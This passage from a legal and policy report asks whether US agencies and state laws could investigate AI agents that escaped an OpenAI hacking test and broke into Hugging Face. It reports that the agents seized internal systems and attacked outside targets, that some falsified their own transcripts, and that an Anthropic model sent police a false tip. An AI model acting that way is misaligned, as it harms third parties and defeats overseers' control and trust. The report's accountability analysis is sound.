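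The law applies to "covered entities", which must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover any company in these sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. CISA estimated that this would include about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies that sell software, so the proposal would probably cover them. The final rule may be narrower, since industry and members of Congress objected to the proposal's breadth.

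### Must the developer report, or only the victim?

CIRCIA places the duty to report a cyberattack on the organization that suffers it. Under *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a section of the U.S. Code, a covered entity that "experiences a covered cyber incident" must report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. An organization whose software attacked someone else has no such duty. If the rule had been in force in July and had covered both companies, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in to its servers, but OpenAI would not.

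CISA would still have learned of OpenAI's role, but late. A victim must identify anyone it reasonably believes responsible, if it has that information, and must send an update when it learns something substantial. In mid-July, the company could have told CISA only that an unidentified AI system had attacked it. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI until July 20, a day before the public found out.

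OpenAI might have had to report what the agents did to its own network. They had taken administrator control of an internal system by July 5 and later took over a research cluster. The definition doesn't require the attacker to come from outside the company. But the damage would have to be substantial, and OpenAI's lawyers might have argued the July 5 episode was too minor.

The law also excludes incidents carried out "in good faith" at the specific request of the system's owner, such as break-ins by testers a company has hired. This exclusion probably would not apply, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack targets inside a test, not to seize the network around it. The required report would describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the agents used and the defenses in place. It would not have to explain how OpenAI trained the model or why staff let the tests continue.

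CIRCIA also leaves out most near misses. The U.S. Code's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a computer system. Attacks on foreign victims could also go unreported. The Australian government has no duty to report to CISA, and OpenAI would have had to report the June break-in at the Australian portal only if the agent had also seriously damaged OpenAI's own systems.

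### What CISA can subpoena

CIRCIA's noncompliance section lets CISA's director ask a covered entity for information if the director has reason to believe it failed to report an incident. If the entity doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can subpoena it. If it still refuses, the attorney general can take it to court.

CISA can send this subpoena only to the company that failed to report. CISA could not use it to question OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was the victim with the duty to report. The section lets CISA compel information but does not provide for sworn testimony. An older power, from 2021, lets CISA subpoena internet providers to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable devices, but it would not help anyone investigate a developer.

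Congress also restricted how the government may use the reports. Officials can use them to counter threats and to prosecute crimes arising from a reported incident, but they generally cannot regulate a company using information that came solely from its report. Information obtained by subpoena has less protection, because CISA's director can pass it to prosecutors or regulators if it might support a case. These rules encourage companies to report promptly, which suits an agency whose main aim is to warn other potential victims. But they also leave CISA with little power to make a company disclose more once it has filed a complete report.

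When a reported incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, CIRCIA requires CISA to review the details and share ways to prevent similar incidents. This resembles a safety investigation, but it gives CISA no extra power to question a developer whose model attacked the victim.

CISA's staff know how to trace an intrusion through a network. Trump's June order also has CISA help set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can voluntarily coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws, according to *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026). But CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and it has no publicly known team for working out why a frontier model behaved as it did. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security also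 dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 reports

The Commerce Department can use a much broader power, section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry toward military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" as necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government can require reports and record keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's premises and property. It can also study whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce has long used section 705 to survey manufacturers.

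Biden's 2023 order on AI applied this power to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. In January 2024 the White House said developers had started to report. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* notes that the Commerce Department would not name the companies, and that industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation.

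In September 2024, Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left Section 705 in place, so Trump or a later president could order new ones. The commerce secretary could probably demand them without a new AI order, because a 2012 executive order already delegates the Section 705 power to department heads.

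The more immediate threat to the power is that it could expire. Congress has renewed parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, and it let them lapse in October and November 2025. They were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. On September 2, Trump signed a law that funds the government through December 11 and extends other programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act, and the extensions listed next to it in the draft ran until December 11.

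Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reports that Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for oil production on October 22, so his administration evidently considers it to be in force. The Act may lapse on December 11 unless Congress acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list Section 705 among the permanent provisions. However, under the section's text, the president keeps the power it grants for two years after the Act ends, so the government could argue that this power survives a lapse.

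### Could Commerce use it to investigate an AI incident?

The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The government could therefore reasonably argue that if the armed forces and essential industries depend on frontier models, it has a defense reason to know whether developers can keep those models under control.

A developer could reply that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and that an inquiry into one company's failed test has little to do with production. No developer is known to have challenged the 2024 demand in court, so no judge has decided how far Section 705 reaches into AI safety. A court would probably uphold a survey of how every frontier developer isolates its tests and how often agents have escaped, but a subpoena to identify who at OpenAI decided to let the test continue on June 27 would be easier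 to contest.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. As of August 13, the bill had no counterpart in the Senate.

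The law also keeps information collected under Section 705 confidential in most cases, and the public never saw the reports from the 2024 program. So Commerce could publish a summary of the industry's practices, but it would have trouble publishing a full account of what went wrong at one developer.

Commerce comes closer than the other agencies in this section to having both legal powers and suitable experts, because it houses CAISI. The secretary could issue a demand under Section 705 and have CAISI's staff analyze the answers. Section 705's right to inspect property might also let them run a model on the developer's machines, though courts have not settled this. But no statute requires Commerce to investigate AI incidents, and it would be using a temporary power over defense industries to do so.

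### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, requires a publicly traded company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA.

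The SEC defines a cyber incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or the data on them. Under this definition, a listed developer would have to disclose an AI agent's takeover of its research cluster if the takeover was material, but it would not have to report an agent's attack on another company as a cyber incident. It might still have to mention the attack elsewhere in its filings if the resulting lawsuits or lost customers could seriously affect its business.

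Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already have these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when their models broke into other organizations, though Anthropic was preparing to go public by late October. A company selling shares to the public must describe its material risks in a registration statement, and SEC staff can ask for more detail before the sale goes ahead. They could ask Anthropic, for example, to say more about how its models escaped from tests. The four-day rule applies once a company goes public, and OpenAI would take on the same duties if it listed.

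The SEC can also investigate private companies, because the ban on securities fraud covers private sales of shares. In 2018 it charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with misleading investors about its technology. If OpenAI raised money while misdescribing its safety record, the SEC could subpoena documents and testimony about what executives knew. This could reveal a lot about the warnings in May, June and July. But the SEC would be comparing what the company knew with what it told investors, so a developer that had been careless but honest might face little risk of being charged.

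The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers broke into, shows how hard it is for the agency to go beyond policing what companies tell investors. In 2023 the SEC accused SolarWinds and its security chief of misleading investors, and also argued that the company's poor cybersecurity violated a law on internal accounting controls. A federal judge rejected the accounting controls argument in 2024 and dismissed most of the case, leaving claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025.

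The Securities and Exchange Commission can publish a report on an investigation even when it brings no charges, though it rarely does. It published one in 2018 after nine companies lost nearly $100 million to fraudulent emails. The commission has no publicly known team that could work out why an AI agent attacked a server.

### What a regulator with engineers can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has strong legal powers and technical staff. Under a 1966 law, it can investigate a crash or a possible safety defect without evidence of a crime or a misled customer. It can demand records and sworn answers, subpoena witnesses, enter factories and impound a crashed vehicle for up to 72 hours. Its engineers can test vehicles at a research center in Ohio. If they find a safety defect, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to recall the vehicles, including for software changes.

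In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order covers crashes in which the system was operating within 30 seconds of impact, so a crash is not exempt because the system switched off just before impact. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

A crash in San Francisco shows how these powers work together. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software that had made the taxi move again. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept closer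 oversight. NHTSA thus dealt with both the software fault and the company's lack of candor, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena want for AI incidents.

NHTSA's work has weaknesses too. It opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 and closed it only in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes and publishing its finding that Tesla had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars, but NHTSA immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had solved the problem. Even a regulator with its own engineers may lack the right specialists. In 2010, when drivers reported that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves, NHTSA had to borrow NASA engineers to examine the electronics and software.

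NHTSA could not use these powers to investigate the Hugging Face breach, because the 1966 law covers only motor vehicles and their equipment. If a frontier model steered a car, the agency could treat it as part of the vehicle and demand evidence from the developer, but it could not investigate the same model for attacking a server. Other product regulators face similar limits. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration can review an AI system that a company intends for diagnosing patients, but that power does not extend to a hacking test.

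### The agencies against the six requirements

None of these agencies is a counterexample to Arnold and Llerena's claim, although Commerce comes fairly close. CISA's grades in the table assume that the reporting rule is in effect; until it is, CISA does not meet the first four requirements. NHTSA's grades below the first row apply only to vehicles.

| Requirement | CISA | Commerce, under Section 705 | SEC | NHTSA |
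|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Partly met: covers a developer only when its own systems suffer an attack | Partly met: covers any company, but only for national defense purposes | Partly met: needs a misled investor or a disclosure duty | Not met: vehicles and their equipment only |
| Notice of incidents | Partly met: victims must report, and most near misses do not count | Partly met: Commerce can order reports, but the Act itself sets no duty to report incidents | Partly met: listed companies must disclose material incidents on their own systems | Met: companies must report crashes and safety defects |
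| Preservation of evidence | Partly met: victims must keep relevant data, for two years under the 2024 proposal | Partly met: Commerce can order developers to keep records, but must do so in advance | Partly met: the duty usually begins when a company expects an inquiry | Met: manufacturers must keep records of safety-related malfunctions |
| Compulsory process | Partly met: information only, from companies that failed to report | Met while the power remains in force | Met: documents and testimony | Met: documents, testimony and inspections |
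| Expert access | Not met: no right to examine a developer's models and no known team for the work | Partly met: a right to inspect property and CAISI's staff nearby, but no clear right to run models | Partly met: can subpoena logs but has no known frontier model specialists | Met: engineers can inspect and test vehicles, though software specialists may be scarce |
| Published findings | Partly met: anonymized summaries | Partly met: industry summaries, with company information mostly confidential | Partly met: may publish a report or bring a case | Partly met: publishes investigation summaries, but need not explain every cause |

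## Would pooling the existing agencies' powers and experts be enough?

The FTC can compel documents and testimony, the FBI can seize evidence, and CAISI has people who can analyze a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena's claim is about single agencies, so a successful joint inquiry would not refute it. But the claim would matter much less, because Congress would have little reason to create a new investigator if the existing agencies could do the job together. The Trump administration says existing law is enough, and in October it set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI.

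### The case for relying on existing law

In September, Trump wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD" in the AI industry. He said it could do so very easily "with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to MeriTalk. In a television interview on October 12, Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, named product liability and corporate responsibility laws as part of the framework for holding developers accountable, MeriTalk reports. He also suggested that outside auditors could report to a company's board while officials kept the ability to check compliance and bring enforcement cases.

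Developers face many possible investigators. National Law Review lists the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and congressional committees, and notes that a single complaint or press report can lead several attorneys general to coordinate their inquiries. This overlap is useful because a company that deceived no customer may still have misled investors or broken a state law.

Victims can also sue, and a private lawsuit may give them more access to a developer's systems than a subpoena gives an agency. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side inspect and test the other's electronic records and physical property. In the New York Times's copyright case, OpenAI set up secured machines on which the newspaper's experts could search OpenAI's training data. A judge might similarly let Hugging Face's experts run the model that attacked the company. Lawsuits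 in the 1990s also exposed what tobacco companies knew, by bringing out millions of pages of their internal documents.

Pooling has also worked before. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, President Bush created a Corporate Fraud Task Force by executive order in 2002. It brought prosecutors together with regulators such as the SEC, and the Justice Department counted more than 1,000 corporate fraud convictions over the next five years.

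These are good arguments for punishing a careless developer, but weaker ones for finding out why an AI agent attacked someone. The agencies fighting corporate fraud already had laws against it and accountants who could read the books. Lawsuits need a plaintiff with something to gain. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of data and might prefer a private settlement, while a near miss may produce no plaintiff at all. Product liability law usually applies to products supplied commercially, and OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack, so a negligence claim would fit better.

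The threat of several investigations may also make the facts harder to obtain. National Law Review advises AI companies to commission "privileged" risk assessments, which lawyers direct so the company can keep the results confidential. Privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying events, so investigators could still demand the logs and question employees, but they might have to repeat the analysis.

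### What the Super Intelligence Force brings together

Trump announced the Force on October 4. Its leaders report to him and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. They are in charge of quite different agencies or offices:

| Leader | Post | What the post could contribute to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, head of the Force | Director of national intelligence | Intelligence about foreign actors, but no power to subpoena a company |
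| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Civil investigative demands and orders for written reports |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Technical staff, and some influence because the Pentagon buys AI systems |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Faster hiring and, in some cases, higher pay for specialists |

Only the FTC has a legal power suited to questioning a developer about a failed test. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The announced leaders do not include the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, or the attorney general.

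The Justice Department has its own task force, which it created in an October 13 memo and announced on November 5. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with the White House group. It organizes AI cases, keeps prosecutors from interfering with each other's cases and develops guidance on charging decisions. It also takes over the work of an earlier task force that challenges state AI laws in court, so the same officials will coordinate federal cases against developers and lawsuits against states that try to regulate those developers.

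The White House group received no new legal powers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the job carried or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models. The group has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, or until about February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement.

Those recommendations could include new legislation. Clayton has said the Force will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista. He cited finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. But federal law lets bank examiners inspect a bank's books without suspecting wrongdoing, and no federal official has a comparable right at an AI developer.

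### Does any law make incident reporting "not optional"?

Five days after Trump announced the Force, it issued its broadest demand. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

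Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The website's spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic says the model appeared to be writing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

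On October 9, after Anthropic had also briefed the White House, the Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes its statement as saying, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the statement called reporting a critical national security duty and said companies must also cooperate with state and federal law enforcement. The statement specified no penalty and no way to enforce it, though *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described it as a mandate.

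No federal statute then in force required developers in general to report such incidents. The cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure had not taken effect, and it would require the victim to report. The administration could have ordered reports under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but no such order has become public. The Force can still apply pressure because the government is a major customer, which may persuade a company that wants federal contracts but does not create a legal duty.

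The FTC's investigation gives OpenAI and Anthropic a stronger reason to be candid. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He had hidden a 2016 data breach while the agency was investigating an earlier one. An executive who hid a relevant AI incident from the FTC during its current investigation might face similar charges. A developer that is not under investigation risks much less by staying silent.

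Clayton's later remarks suggest that the reporting demand was not yet a settled rule. On October 17 he said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat" and that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. But MeriTalk describes the task force as still considering mandatory reporting requirements then, eight days after the task force had called reporting "not optional". The Force had started work by October 16, when *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". By early December, no binding reporting rule or penalty for late reporting had become public.

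Even a binding rule would not have produced a prompt report about the Philadelphia tip. The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28, during a review of old transcripts, and told the police nine days later. A deadline that began at discovery could have shortened only those nine days. To shorten the ten weeks before discovery, the government would have to require developers to monitor their agents.

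### What did companies promise in the White House Accord?

The Force says its work builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The one-page text commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*.

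Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the Accord creates no federal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also sets no detailed technical standards for the audits. Even a court willing to enforce the text would struggle to say how good a control must be to count as "robust". The FTC could still bring a deception case over a broken promise, but it would be enforcing Section 5 rather than the Accord.

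The Accord would also give an investigator little information. Auditors report to the company's own board, and the text does not require the board to share anything with the government or the public. The Accord does say that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

On December 3, the administration met the companies and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but there is no penalty for missing them.

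### A joint inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Suppose the government had prepared a joint inquiry before July 2026, using only existing powers. FTC lawyers would issue legal demands and FBI specialists would trace the intrusion. CAISI would lend analysts, and METR would work under contract.

The inquiry would probably have begun when Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, around July 16. The company needed no special legal authority to ask the FBI for help, and it could let FBI agents examine its servers. But at that point it knew only that an AI system had attacked it. The FBI could have subpoenaed the internet companies whose services the attacker had used, which might eventually have led to OpenAI. OpenAI had no clear duty to come forward, and it says it did not discover its role until July 20. The joint team would therefore have spent its first days investigating an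 unknown attacker while OpenAI held the most important records.

Some of those records might already have disappeared. Once the team identified OpenAI, the FTC could have sent the company a letter, backed by the criminal law on obstruction, telling it to preserve its logs, messages and models. Under the Stored Communications Act, the FBI can also require companies that store data or carry messages for others to preserve records for 90 days, and it can renew the request for another 90. OpenAI's records of its own tests may fall outside that law, but copies on a cloud provider's servers might not. Neither step would have recovered the histories that test machines wiped when they reset.

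Getting the company's internal messages would have been easier. The FTC could demand documents and sworn testimony about why staff let the test continue on June 27 and restarted it on July 7, if it was investigating a possible Section 5 violation. The FBI could seek the same evidence through a grand jury. The joint team would have to choose carefully between them, because one agency can share what it collects more freely than the other.

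### What could the agencies share with each other?

The FTC can share evidence with prosecutors, but prosecutors generally can't share grand jury evidence with the FTC because of secrecy rules. So the team should let the FTC collect most of the documents, and use a grand jury only if signs of intent emerge. Evidence that Hugging Face hands over voluntarily, or that agents seize under a search warrant, is usually easier to share.

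Close cooperation between agencies also carries legal risks. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed parallel civil and criminal investigations but warned the government against bringing a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. In 2005 a federal judge threw out testimony that Richard Scrushy, former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, had given the SEC, because prosecutors had secretly influenced the questioning. If FBI agents wrote the FTC's questions for OpenAI's engineers, defense lawyers would raise the same objection.

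Many engineers would probably refuse to answer questions once they knew the FBI was involved. Pooling the agencies' powers can address this because the FTC, with the attorney general's approval, can order a witness to testify, and prosecutors then cannot use the testimony against that person. The attorney general would have to accept that a later prosecution might become much harder, but this would often be worthwhile in an inquiry whose main purpose is to find out what happened.

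People who can interpret the logs also need access to them. CAISI is not a law enforcement agency, so the FTC could not simply give it the logs, but the FTC's rules allow consultants and contractors to see such material if they promise in writing not to disclose it. The simplest arrangement would be for CAISI's analysts to work temporarily for the FTC. They would need OpenAI's consent to take the logs back to CAISI to improve its tests.

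CAISI's analysts may know relevant facts about OpenAI's models from voluntary testing, but federal employees can face criminal charges for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authorization. Even if the law allowed the analysts to tell the FTC, developers might then stop giving CAISI unreleased models, and the government would lose much of its routine testing to improve one investigation.

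METR could join as an FTC contractor, but it is a potential witness and depends on developers for access to their models. Federal contracting rules require agencies to address such conflicts of interest. The FTC could limit METR to technical questions, or hire specialists who do not rely on the companies, if it could find enough.

### Could the team run the model?

With the logs, the specialists could probably reconstruct the attack at least as well as METR and Redwood did, and they would have months instead of days. To learn what caused it, they would also need to rerun the agents with different instructions and barriers, but the joint team has no reliable way to make OpenAI allow this.

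CAISI's voluntary agreement with OpenAI would be of limited help, because the company could refuse to hand over the main model in the attack.

The FTC could demand a copy of the model as evidence. OpenAI would have strong reasons to fight that demand, since the model is valuable and can break into other companies, and a government copy could leak. A judge might also ask why a consumer protection case needs a copy. An FBI search warrant could cover the model, but only with probable cause.

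To rerun the July test, which involved about 1,200 agents, the team would need the surrounding software, a secure copy of the test environment and a lot of computing power, as well as the research model itself. OpenAI has all of these, so the practical solution would be a supervised rerun on its machines. The company might agree to one to avoid a court fight, but it could bargain over which experiments to allow. The team could more easily test GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part, but the result might not apply to the research model.

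### Would the public learn the result?

A team that wanted to publish its findings would have reason to gather as much evidence as possible under Section 6(b), because the rules on grand juries and civil investigative demands keep most other evidence confidential. But Section 6(b) orders don't produce sworn testimony, which is the best evidence of what employees knew, so that evidence would be the hardest to publish. The team could ask OpenAI to consent to a joint account, but this would give the company some control over the text, as it had over METR and Redwood's report.

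Political pressure could also delay publication. CAISI has already stopped publishing most of its assessments because the White House told it to, and the Force answers to the president and his chief of staff. No statute would require anyone to finish the inquiry or release its findings.

### What would pooling change?

The joint inquiry receives the same six grades as the FTC alone, but its access to experts would be better than the grade suggests. That criterion remains "partly met", although the available experts would go from a dozen generalist technologists to people who have tested frontier models. A determined joint team could probably explain what OpenAI's staff knew and reconstruct most of what the agents did. It might be unable to establish the cause, and it could struggle to publish its findings.

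| Requirement | Grade for the joint inquiry | What pooling adds to the FTC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Met | The FBI can also investigate possible crimes |
| Notice of incidents | Not met | Victims' reports to the FBI reach the FTC sooner, but developers still have no general duty to report |
| Preservation of evidence | Partly met | The FBI can make some cloud providers preserve copies |
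| Compulsory process | Met | Grand jury subpoenas and search warrants become available, with limits on sharing |
| Expert access | Partly met | CAISI and METR can analyze the evidence, but the team has no clear right to run the model |
| Published findings | Partly met | Little, and a grand jury would add more secrecy |

The administration could improve several of these grades without Congress by using the commerce secretary's power under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Commerce could order developers to report escapes and keep logs, and inspectors might gain access to the machines that run the models. It would still be unclear how far that power reaches, and there would still be limits on publishing what Commerce collects.

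## Can the states or Congress investigate instead?

State attorneys general and congressional committees can compel a developer to hand over documents and testify, and neither needs the president's approval. Alabama and California have subpoenaed OpenAI, and California has sued it. California has a law written for frontier developers, but state officials say it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

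### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. It also requires them to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response agency, normally every three months.

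A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

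*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. This verification is weak for incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to subpoena documents, question employees or examine a model.

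### Why the breach did not count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No |
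| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes this to the law's exclusion of the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

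The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. The statute's definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could foreseeably contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't demonstrate that kind of risk. Someone else could answer that a model able to break into one company unprompted might do the same to a hospital network.

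Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood revealed that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. That finding makes deception easier to argue, although the falsifications they found were small tests. The developer makes the first judgment on all of this, and the office cannot compel the evidence it would need to check that judgment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

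State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is probably right, since SB 1047's list of possible incidents included autonomous behavior that no user had requested. But it, too, required the incident to demonstrably increase the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened. In August it called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring might have caught the attack sooner.

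Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that the versions lawmakers and the governor receive may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without company names.

### What New York, Illinois and the auditor laws add

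New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. The department already examines the cybersecurity of banks and insurers, so the new office will have colleagues who know how to inspect a company. However, the department's subpoena power over financial firms may not extend to AI developers. Arnold and Llerena write that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so neither state's law would clearly have required a report of the breach.

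Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Annual audits will begin in 2028. They should give investigators a record of a developer's controls before an incident, which nobody outside OpenAI had in July. But auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, and a yearly audit is poorly suited to finding out why agents broke into a server in a particular week.

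California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* stresses that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, although an audit can help reduce their legal liability.

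Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not check their own earlier work, or audit a company if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. These rules would give later investigators more trustworthy records. Registration was due to become mandatory in 2029, but on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier developers' offices. If California does this, it could have qualified people on site when an incident happens, though they would not be state investigators with subpoena power.

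### Attorneys general and their subpoenas

State attorneys general rely mostly on older laws. Every state bans deceptive business practices, often in terms that resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, and attorneys general can generally subpoena documents and testimony before they sue. State courts enforce these subpoenas. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court adopted much the same lenient test that federal courts apply to federal agencies' subpoenas.

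In August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve all records related to the breach and halt its internal hacking tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. A company that deletes relevant records after receiving such a letter risks penalties in later litigation, even though the letter is not a court order.

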